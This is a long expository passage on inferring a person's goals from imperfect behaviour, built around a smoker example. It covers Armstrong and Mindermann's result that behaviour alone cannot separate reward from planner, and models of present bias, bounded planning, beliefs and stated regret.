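Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this doubt in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits her policy $\pi$ when $p(R)=\pi$. They assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ and the environment perfectly, and so only has to split the policy into a goal and a way of pursuing it.

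The smoker who lights up on eight occasions out of ten has at least three such explanations.

| Explanation | Utility of smoking minus abstaining | How she chooses | Chance of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen smoker | 1.39 | Usually takes what she prefers ($\beta=1$) | 80% |
| Self-thwarter | –1.39 | Usually takes what she likes less ($\beta=-1$) | 80% |
| Creature of habit | 0 | Smokes 80% of the time, whatever she wants | 80% |

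All three give a 30% chance of exactly eight cigarettes on ten occasions, and they agree on the probability of every longer record too, so watching for longer never changes an observer's odds between them. An observer who starts out thinking the keen smoker 99 times as likely as the self-thwarter will still think so after a million cigarettes.

The smoker's statement that she wants to quit does not settle whether she smokes out of habit or because she likes smoking, since speaking is behaviour too. She may say it out of habit in the first case, or because she enjoys the sympathy in the second.

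Changing the environment does not settle whether she is a keen smoker or a self-thwarter either. Suppose a tax rise cuts her smoking to three occasions in ten. If she is a keen smoker, the price now outweighs the pleasure by 0.85. If she is a self-thwarter, she avoids what she wants, so the tax must have made smoking more attractive to her, and she now prefers it by 0.85. This would mean that she enjoys paying tax, which is hard to believe only because we assume that people like to keep their money. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this ambiguity differs from those Amin and Singh studied, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal agent in more environments.

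### Every reward function fits

In general, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Observing the principal's behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Likewise, any planner that can produce a given policy does so for at least one reward function.

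Armstrong and Mindermann then pick out three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy. To describe them for the smoker, who has a cigarette on eight of the ten evenings, we treat each evening as a separate state.

- The indifferent planner ignores its input and returns $\pi$. Its partner is a reward function that is zero everywhere. The smoker wants nothing and goes through the motions.
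- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner, $R_\pi$, gives 1 for the action she actually takes and 0 for any other. She earns a point for smoking on the eight evenings and for abstaining on the two, and has never made a mistake.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its partner is $-R_\pi$. Everything she has ever done is a mistake.

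A successor that maximised the zero reward function would have no reason to do anything. One that maximised $R_\pi$ would keep her doing exactly what she does now. One that maximised $-R_\pi$ would hide her cigarettes on eight evenings and urge her to smoke one on the other two.

Nobody would propose any of these explanations for a real smoker, but they show how little a perfect fit establishes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the planner and reward function together is greater than the entropy of the policy. If the three explanations in the table are equally likely, an observer who is certain that she smokes 80% of the time still has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about why. The paper also claims that someone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce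 the reward function. This does not always hold, because the indifferent planner fits every reward function equally well.

### What a wrong guess can cost

A successor that cannot identify the reward function might still hope to find a policy that does fairly well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a result that Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). It concerns regret, which is how much a policy loses compared with the best one available. If the successor follows policy $\sigma$ and the true reward function is $R$, then

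$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R)=V^*_R-V^{\sigma}_R,$$

where $V^{\sigma}_R$ is the total reward it can expect and $V^*_R$ is the most it could have got. When any reward function might be the true one, every policy $\sigma$ satisfies

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\sigma',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma',R).$$

So even the most careful policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

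Suppose the successor controls whether the smoker has a cigarette on each of ten evenings. If she likes smoking, each evening with a cigarette is worth 1 and each evening without is worth 0. If she hates it, the values are reversed. A successor that gives her a cigarette on $k$ evenings loses $10-k$ if she likes smoking and $k$ if she hates it. These losses add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Giving her a cigarette on five evenings limits the worst loss to 5, while always or never giving her one risks losing all 10. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, in which no policy does better than alternating between them, which loses half the attainable value.

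The general proof uses the same pairing. Everitt and colleagues studied a machine whose reward signal may be false. If the signal can be false in any way, then for every possible world there is another in which the machine sees the same signals but the true rewards are reversed. The machine must act the same way in both, so it cannot do well in both. Armstrong and Mindermann replaced the signal with the principal's behaviour, and whatever falsifies the signal with her planner.

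This is a worst-case result, and a successor with good reasons to think the self-thwarter unlikely can expect to do much better. But it needs a basis for that belief, and a modest assumption may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also consider machines that know that at most two states give false readings. With ten states at risk, they construct a case in which a machine that tries to maximize the true reward settles in a state worth 0.1 while another is worth 1, because it cannot discover which readings are false. If something similar holds for behaviour, assuming that the principal seldom makes mistakes would not be enough.

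### Preferring the simplest explanation

Computer scientists call such results "no free lunch" theorems, and they normally get around them by preferring simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. For example, the record of past mornings fits both "the sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day until next Tuesday". We prefer the first rule because the exception makes the second longer without making it fit any better. One might hope that Occam's razor would also rule out the self-thwarter.

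Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Given a program for any pair $(p,R)$ that fits the principal, one more instruction, applying $p$ to $R$, produces her policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, they build a planner that returns the policy whatever its input, and pair it with a reward of zero. For $R_\pi$, they build a reward that checks whether each action matches the policy, and pair it with a planner that searches for the highest reward. Negating both the planner and the reward in this second pair gives the anti-greedy version.

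If these steps never add more than $c$ bits, then for every pair that fits,

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. Since the inequality covers the simplest fitting pair as well, all three are within $c$ bits of the simplest explanation there is.

A similar argument applies to the true pair. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$. Since the two pairs differ only by these negations, the keen smoker and the self-thwarter are about equally simple, even though they have opposite goals.

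Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Penalising slow programs would not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function would still allow a reward of zero, which is as simple as possible, and requiring a simple planner would still allow the greedy planner, which is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could then use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest, dividing the complexity in any proportion.

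The length of a program also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of the smoker and every other account takes a million characters. The theorem fails in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to reasonable languages, in which the constructions above are short, and they concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. This gap in the formal result is little help to a designer, who would need to know the sensible account already to build such a language.

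### The part that is a conjecture

These proofs show that bad explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one, but not that a simplicity prior would choose a bad one. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so small differences in length matter a great deal. If the keen smoker were the shortest explanation and the two minus signs added ten bits, the prior would favour her over the self-thwarter by 1,024 to 1.

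Occam's razor fails only if the account that people would call reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and say that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. A formal argument would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

They first argue that a reasonable account contains a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account has to imply how strong this effect, known as anchoring, is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because they treat the principal as never mistaken or as always mistaken.

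They also argue that this detail goes beyond what the policy contains, because people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People shown the Allais paradox disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a particular account of the smoker's mistakes also contains information about whoever wrote it. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour.

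None of this is conclusive. A reasonable account may be enormously complex, but so is the policy, and only the difference in their complexity matters. Extra information also doesn't always make a description longer, because the shortest program for the policy already contains details that cannot be recovered from the policy, such as the order of the program's calculations.

A similar argument could be made about physics, but physicists still trust simplicity because they expect the true laws and starting state to be the shortest description of events. One could instead describe the same events with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event, or with a starting state that lists every event and a law that does nothing. Given the true laws, a short program could produce either list. If the shortest description of a person's behaviour consisted of her real goals and biases, Occam's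 razor might find them too.

If decisions come from many interacting processes, as in Christiano's picture of the brain, the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour probably describes cravings, routines and imitation of friends without labelling any of them as her goal. Someone would then have to decide which of these a successor should respect and which it should correct, and add those decisions to the description. It is therefore plausible, though unproven, that the shortest description does not separate her goals from her mistakes.

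Reviewers of an earlier draft for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) found the same weak point. One thought the regret result was too similar to that of Everitt and colleagues to be new, and considered the failure of simplicity the main contribution. But this reviewer objected that the draft did not justify its assumption about complexity, and that the constant in its theorems might be large. Armstrong and Mindermann explained the assumption in their reply, which the reviewer found convincing enough to raise the paper's score.

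### Looking inside the principal

The theorem concerns policies, so it leaves open whether other evidence could better separate goals from mistakes. Two people might behave identically while thinking differently, and a brain scan might reveal the difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. Her reward function in the second case is the exact negative of that in the first, but her action is the same.

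If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could reveal her goal. A program designed to win money would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above one half. A program designed to please Bob would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. Both programs can call on the same hand, so the call alone doesn't show which goal Alice has.

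This is a sound objection to treating the policy as the only possible evidence, and internal evidence may well narrow the possibilities. A scan might show, for example, that the smoker weighs up each cigarette, which would count against the explanation that he smokes out of habit. But we can read Alice's code only if the variable named "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, and brains have no named variables. In a forum exchange with Armstrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a function that took a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

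The smoker example shows why that function is hard to write. Suppose the scan finds that a craving precedes every cigarette. The craving might be a desire for something she enjoys, or it might stop her from doing what she wants. The scan gives the successor much more information about how she comes to smoke, but the successor still has to classify the craving as part of her goals or as a source of mistakes.

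### Why people can do it anyway

People regularly infer each other's goals, and they often agree. For example, nobody who sees a man run after a departing bus concludes that he wanted to miss it. This agreement would be hard to explain if behaviour were compatible with every goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. These normative assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, someone watching the man at the bus stop assumes that he is not systematically defeating his own goals. Like other social skills, this inference feels easy but is very hard to program.

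The reply shows that the theorem is consistent with everyday life, and it makes the theorem less worrying. A successor does not have to take the self-thwarter seriously just because she fits the data. It may use the assumptions that people use, if somebody can find out what they are. But agreement among observers does not prove them right, and they might agree about the man and the bus yet disagree about the smoker, the case where a successor most needs the answer.

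### The same gap in philosophy and economics

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. In this comparison, the smoker's behaviour is the "is" and the reward function, which specifies what the successor should aim at, is the "ought".

To call the eight cigarettes mistakes is to judge them by a standard, and a list of what she does doesn't include one. This is true even if whether she wants to quit is a fact about her, like her height.

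A related difficulty arises even when people make no mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, suppose that a person always chooses what makes her happiest, but that her happiness may depend on the options she had as well as the one she took. They prove that, whatever she chooses, any situation could be the one in which she is happiest. In their extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death. She might be happiest if death were her only option, but her choices would never reveal it. Asking her to choose between the two situations does not help, because she has both options while she is choosing.

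Kőszegi and Rabin willingly use common sense to resolve the example, but they want economists to admit that it is an assumption. The problem is more serious for a successor deciding whether to remove the cigarettes from the smoker's house. Her choices while cigarettes are available don't show whether she would be happier with none in the house. She might be, yet never throw them out because doing so would make her feel weak.

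Kőszegi and Rabin also argue that choices alone cannot distinguish mistaken behaviour from correct behaviour, and they suggest measuring happiness as well. They cite a 2002 study by Gruber and Mullainathan in which people with the characteristics of likely smokers were happier on average where tobacco taxes were higher. This is evidence about which situation suits such people, whether or not their smoking is a mistake. Such evidence helps a successor only if reported happiness is a good guide to what the principal values, another assumption that her choices cannot confirm. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (December 2008) finds serious conceptual difficulties both in measuring well-being directly and in recovering hidden objectives from incoherent choices.

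Sometimes a very weak assumption is enough to separate goals from mistakes. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes a person betting on a fair coin. After six heads in a row, her bets imply a 55% chance of tails. If she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that tails is more likely, which is false. An observer who knows she believes this can infer her preferences from her other bets. If after six heads she chooses to receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, she probably prefers blueberries, because she chose them for the outcome she thinks is more likely.

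This works because a fair coin has a known probability of one half, so the observer can check her belief against it. If the smoker underestimates her risk of lung cancer, a successor can check that belief in much the same way. But if she knows the risks and smokes anyway, there is no correct rate of smoking to compare with her eight evenings out of ten.

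## Building a model of the principal's mistakes

There is no correct rate of smoking to compare the smoker with, so a designer who wants to treat some of her cigarettes as mistakes has to specify how she goes wrong. The usual way is to write a generative model, a program that takes a person's goals, beliefs and biases as inputs and gives the probability of each choice she might make. The observer then uses the model to infer the inputs from her choices.

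The designer first decides which biases to include and gives each one a parameter, such as how steeply the person discounts the future. The observer gives every combination $\theta$ of goals, beliefs and biases a prior probability $P(\theta)$, and uses the program to calculate how probable the observed choices $a$ would be under that combination. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

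To calculate the probability that the principal wants to abstain, the observer adds up the probabilities of all combinations of goals and biases in which she does. The biases don't have to be known in advance, because the observer infers them together with the goals. The method avoids degenerate explanations only because the designer has left them out of the program.

### The smoker with present bias

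Evans and colleagues model present bias with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. If $k=1$ and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 2.4 of pleasure at once and costs her 6 one step later, and that $k=5$. When the cigarette is in front of her, its value to her and her chance of smoking it are

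$$2.4-\frac{6}{1+5}=1.4, \qquad P(\text{smoke})=\frac{e^{1.4}}{1+e^{1.4}}\approx 0.80.$$

Without discounting, the cigarette is worth 2.4 – 6 = –3.6 to this woman, so she would do better to refuse every one. Eight cigarettes in ten evenings seemed to show a preference of 1.39 for smoking, but her preferences and discounting explain them just as well.

An observer cannot tell from those ten evenings that the smoker is this woman. Someone who does not discount, and for whom the harm from a cigarette is only 1, also values it at 1.4 and smokes just as often. Even an observer who knows that $k=5$ learns only the pleasure minus a sixth of the harm. The full value, which is the pleasure minus all of the harm, is negative only if the harm is above 1.68.

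Choices made in advance can help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the smoker decides one step ahead whether to have the cigarette. The pleasure is then one step away and the harm is two steps away, so the cigarette is worth 2.4/6 – 6/11, or about –0.15, and she chooses it 46% of the time. The woman who does not discount still chooses it 80% of the time. If the smoker chooses the cigarette on four of ten occasions, the evidence favours present bias over the other account by about 42 to 1.

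The observer doesn't need to know $k$ for this. If pleasure $u$ and cost $c$ make her lean against the cigarette one step ahead, then

$$\frac{u}{1+k}<\frac{c}{1+2k}, \quad\text{so}\quad u<c\,\frac{1+k}{1+2k}\le c,$$

and the cost exceeds the pleasure for any $k$. The difficulty is that she leans only slightly, because she discounts both outcomes heavily. An observer without two definite accounts to compare would need roughly 760 advance choices before a rate of 46% stood two standard errors below one half.

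The calculation also contains a value judgement. The designer treats the undiscounted total as what she wants, and so favours the choice she makes when planning over her choice to smoke, whereas Bernheim and Rangel would keep both choices.

### Foreseeing temptation

A person who discounts this way may or may not know it. Evans and colleagues write the value of action $a$ in state $s$, judged from $d$ steps away, as

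$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is what she expects to do there. When she acts, $d$ is 0 and she follows the Boltzmann formula. A naive planner predicts $a'$ as if her later self would still see things from today's distance. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0 when predicting $a'$, and so predicts her own behaviour correctly.

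If someone offers the smoker a free packet one step before the evening, the naive planner expects a 46% chance of smoking, while the sophisticated planner correctly expects 80%. Both have a reason to refuse the packet, but the sophisticated planner's reason is nearly twice as strong (0.117 against 0.067).

The difference between naive and sophisticated planners is clearer in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, reaches the second donut store on the way and goes in. This is a poor route to either destination, since she never gets to the cafe and the first donut store was nearer to her starting point. A naive planner would take it, because from a distance she prefers the cafe and does not foresee that she will want a donut when she reaches the store. Beth takes a longer route to the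 cafe that avoids the second donut store, as a sophisticated planner would.

The model infers from Alice's walk that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set off for it, but not much more, because she didn't walk past the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have made her detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. The model assigns probabilities to her beliefs and values jointly, so a high probability that she believed the shop was open goes with a high value for noodles.

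In a third example, the same person eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. Under a model without present bias, the inference is that she prefers donuts and that the cafe visit was noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because on that occasion she went out of her way to avoid the donuts. That probability rises if the observer initially considers erratic choices less likely.

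The method requires a map of the environment and a prior over every parameter. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors on limited ranges and calculated the result over a grid of possible values, which is practical for a few restaurants but not for a person's life. The method needs very little behaviour, but that behaviour must include an episode that distinguishes a bias from a preference, such as Beth's detour.

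### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented and can't be asked what they wanted, so Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw the walker go to the cafe twice, then rated four explanations of a new walk. They rated yielding to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

In the second, 71 people without that history wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation below both. Present bias explains the walks only if the values fall in a narrow range, so Bayes' rule gives it a lower probability.

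In the third, 50 people saw the three meals and judged which restaurant the person preferred. Of these, 54% chose the cafe, close to the model's 0.59, but the 95% interval of 47% to 61% includes an even split. The share of people who choose an answer is also not the same as one observer's confidence in it. The result still counts against the simple rule that people prefer what they choose most often, because under that rule, most judges would have chosen the donuts.

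This agreement shows only that the model captures some of how people interpret each other. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a standard other than human inferences for judging such algorithms.

### Plans that fail

A person can also weigh every outcome correctly and still not get what she wants, because she didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts, and plans again whenever its plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Each time it plans, it draws a random search budget, which limits how many future situations it examines. It tends to examine those that look closest to its goal, then carries out the steps that lead to the last one it examined.

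The observer keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. Unlike standard inverse reinforcement learning, this method doesn't have to solve the whole problem in advance for every possible goal.

The researchers tested the method in a maze with three coloured gems, where each key opens one door and is then used up. Some agents went back for a key they had neglected, and some locked themselves out permanently. Over ten such runs, the method's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the average guesses of human observers, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model, even though that model was given each agent's whole path in advance. There were only eight human observers. On mazes that five real people had solved, the method's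 top guess was right 79% of the time after three quarters of the path.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two further kinds of mistake in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. The agent sometimes makes a move it did not intend, and it sometimes confuses its goal with a similar one, for instance by stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" when it wants "pear". In one maze, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. Human judges immediately conclude that the agent wants the red gem, although they can see that it will never get there. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifts towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent can still reach without a key.

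This is a serious fault in a model meant for a helper, because people need help most when they have just made their goal unreachable. The newer model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people. Alanqary and colleagues had tuned its parameters to those judgements, but it also did better than the rival models under most other settings. On runs where the agent had just taken a few false steps, models that included only random action errors did slightly better.

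Both models assume that the agent has one of a short list of goals, and that the observer knows the list and the rules of the environment. They also need the agent's moves in order, because the evidence is in where it turns back. People have more goals than anyone can list, and pursue many of them only as means to others, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.

The smoker may have the same trouble as the agent in the maze. Suppose she doesn't think of the next morning and considers only the 2.4 of pleasure. With $\beta$ at 0.58, she again smokes 80% of the time. If a note on the packet then reminds her of the next morning's displeasure of 6, and she gives it full weight, her rate falls to 11%. A smoker with present bias would smoke as often as before after reading the same note.

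### Beliefs, and reasons the observer cannot see

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of decisions since the 1980s, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) review both fields and show that the mathematics developed in each is almost the same. The largest published application they know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

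The two fields interpret the Boltzmann formula differently. In the economists' version, each option's value to a person has a part the observer can model and a part only she can see. She always takes the best option, but her choices look random to the observer, who can't see the second part. For example, the smoker may have had a sore throat on the two evenings when she abstained.

A successor that wants to improve on her choices needs to know whether the two evenings were errors. If they were, giving her a cigarette every time would raise her average utility from 1.11 to 1.39. If she had good reasons, her own choices give her an average utility of ln 5, or 1.61, and giving her a cigarette every time would lower it to 1.39. She smokes 80% of the time in both cases, so the successor needs to find out more about those two evenings, perhaps by asking her.

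Her beliefs are also uncertain. Suppose she gives the future full weight but thinks the harm of 6 has a one-in-six chance of happening, when it is certain. The cigarette then seems worth 2.4 – 1 = 1.4 to her, as it did with present bias.

Rawat and Rust explain the difficulty by counting free numbers. With two states, such as craving and calm, and two actions, her policy contains two, while her discount factor, rewards and beliefs about what follows each action contain eleven by their count. Economists usually supply the missing information by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, that the discount factor is known, and that the reward of one action is known in every state. Some recent methods learn directly from recorded outcomes without modeling beliefs, but they also implicitly assume that the person's beliefs are accurate.

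One can instead assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win. If winning the game has a reward of 1 and losing has a reward of 0, we can infer what the players believe about their chances from where they choose to serve. The study attributes their suboptimal play to distortions in these beliefs. We can't assume the smoker's goal in this way, because the goal is what we are trying to infer.

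Different data can distinguish between the explanations of her smoking. The table gives the chance that she smokes in three new situations. In these, the reminder brings to mind only what she already believes.

| Why she smokes 80% of the time | Full value of a cigarette | She chooses one step ahead | She gets a reminder of the cost | She learns the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has present bias | –3.6 | 46% | 80% | 80% |
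| The cost does not occur to her | –3.6 | 80% | 11% | 11% |
| She thinks the harm unlikely | –3.6 | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| She likes smoking and the harm is small | 1.4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A successor that could try all three explanations could probably tell which was right, if the right one was among them. Real smokers are probably a mixture. Rawat and Rust also find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether someone falls short because she cannot optimize or because she has false beliefs.

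### Learning the bias from data

Writing down every bias by hand takes a lot of work, and psychologists keep finding new ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner instead. They used simulated agents moving around a grid to train a neural network that can imitate many ways of planning. Some agents had present bias, and others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence.

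A network that may learn any planner could settle on a degenerate one, so the method needed a further assumption. In one version, the network first trained on tasks with known rewards to learn how the agent planned, then used that planner to infer rewards in new tasks. In the other, it had no known rewards but started as a nearly optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

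Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and using one in place of an exact planner lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

To apply the version with known rewards to the smoker, an observer could pay her to play a game with immediate and delayed prizes, estimate $k$ from her play, and use that $k$ to interpret her smoking. This assumes that she discounts nicotine at the same rate as money and wants only the money from the game. The version without known rewards assumes that she is nearly rational to begin with, which is least plausible for the principals whose mistakes most need modeling.

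### A principal who is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* asks how much an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer trying different genres. The observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

The weaker of its two assumptions is that the principal is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can do almost as well as she does by guessing that the best option is whatever she chose last. Each guess has the same loss as her previous choice, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1.

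In general, the observer cannot learn more than this. A viewer who has watched only thrillers may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like all films equally. She has no regret in either case. Any estimate of her rewards is therefore wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of the two cases, however long the observer watches her.

The stronger assumption is that she is a Boltzmann learner, whose estimate of her own rewards approaches the truth. She still occasionally chooses even the options she likes least, so the observer can infer how much better or worse each option is from how often she chooses it, as in the calculation that gave 1.39. If her own total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also shrinks to zero, although the guarantee weakens when she chooses some option very rarely.

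| What the observer wants to recover | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open, conjectured possible |
| The probabilities with which she would choose once she knew her rewards | Impossible | Open, conjectured possible |
| The rewards themselves | Impossible | Possible, once their total is fixed |

In a single repeated choice, if every estimated reward is within $e$ of the truth, the option with the highest estimated reward is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. The remaining open question about the best action is whether there is a guarantee that does not weaken when the principal avoids some options, as the paper conjectures.

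Both assumptions fail for the smoker. If she smokes on 80% of a thousand evenings, and one option is better than the other by 1 each evening, she loses 200 in total if smoking is better and 800 if abstaining is. Her loss grows in proportion to the number of evenings, so she is not a no-regret learner unless she is indifferent. An observer who assumed that she was a Boltzmann learner would conclude that after a thousand evenings she had learned that she preferred smoking.

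### Several imperfect examples of one goal

All the methods so far need some model of how choices arise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without one and ask only how badly each demonstrator performs. Someone declares that demonstrator $k$, who follows policy $\pi_k$, falls short of the best possible performance by at most $\epsilon_k$. A reward function $r$ remains feasible if, for every demonstrator,

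$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k,$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward from following $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. Each demonstrator can only remove candidates, so the feasible set never grows. If the declared bounds are true, it always contains the true reward.

The demonstrators can be one person in different circumstances. Let smoking have reward $x$ and abstaining $1-x$, since Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1. At home the smoker smokes on 80% of evenings. She falls short of the best possible expected reward by $0.2(2x-1)$ if smoking is better, and by $0.8(1-2x)$ if abstaining is better. If this shortfall is at most 0.1, $x$ must lie between 0.44 and 0.75. She then spends a month at her sister's house and smokes on 10% of evenings, and someone declares a bound of 0.05 for that month. $x$ must then lie between 0.25 and 0.53, so both bounds hold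 only if $x$ is between 0.44 and 0.53.

Strong preferences for smoking are now ruled out, but $x=0.5$, at which she is indifferent, is still possible. Kim and colleagues choose the single reward function under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a poor baseline, such as acting at random. Using only the evenings at home, this method gives $x=0.75$, meaning that she prefers to smoke. Including the month at her sister's lowers her average smoking rate to 45%, below the 50% of random choice, and the method gives $x=0.44$, meaning that she prefers to abstain. If the observer had recorded two months at home and one at her sister's, and entered each month as a separate demonstrator, the average would be 57% and the method would again give a preference for smoking.

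The method does much better when different demonstrators make different mistakes. In one test, agents crossed a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each agent knew only one. Judged by the inferred reward, the best policy fell short by 0.389 with a single agent and by 0.043 with all 20. A standard method based on the Boltzmann model barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to the detours that most agents took.

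Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required five tools, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of the tools. The model preferred the correct solution to one with at most a single error 75% of the time. In both tests, at least one demonstrator got each thing that had to be learned right.

Smokers with present bias all err in the same direction, so recording more of them would not supply the missing information. A bound on how badly they do would wrongly exclude the true reward if it were tight, and fail to rule out either answer if it were loose. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation tasks, but for the smoker that check requires someone who can already judge how well she is doing.

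## Taking the missing assumptions from human judgement

Before an observer can infer what the smoker wants, someone has to judge which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no one can derive this judgement from her behaviour alone, but people make such judgements about each other every day and often agree. A designer might therefore take the judgement from the smoker herself, people who know her, a theory of what it takes to have goals, or text in which people discuss each other's behaviour.

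It is fairly easy to rule out the degenerate explanations, in which she wants nothing, has never made a mistake or makes only mistakes, but it is harder to explain the cigarettes correctly.

### What the smoker says about herself

The smoker says she wishes she did not smoke. Treated only as behaviour, this remark is consistent with every explanation of her. But a designer can assume that when the principal calls a choice a mistake, the alternative would usually have served her goals better. This assumption excludes all three degenerate explanations. If she wanted nothing or had never made a mistake, she would have nothing to regret, and if she always erred, she would have reason to regret all her choices, not only smoking.

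The more likely she would be to make the remark even if she didn't want to quit, the weaker it is as evidence that she does. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit says so nine times out of ten when the subject comes up, and a smoker who is happy to carry on says the same with probability $q$, only to please the listener. Hearing the remark then multiplies the odds that she wants to quit by $0.9/q$. In the table, the odds before the remark are even.

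| Chance $q$ that a contented smoker says it to please | Odds that she wants to quit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

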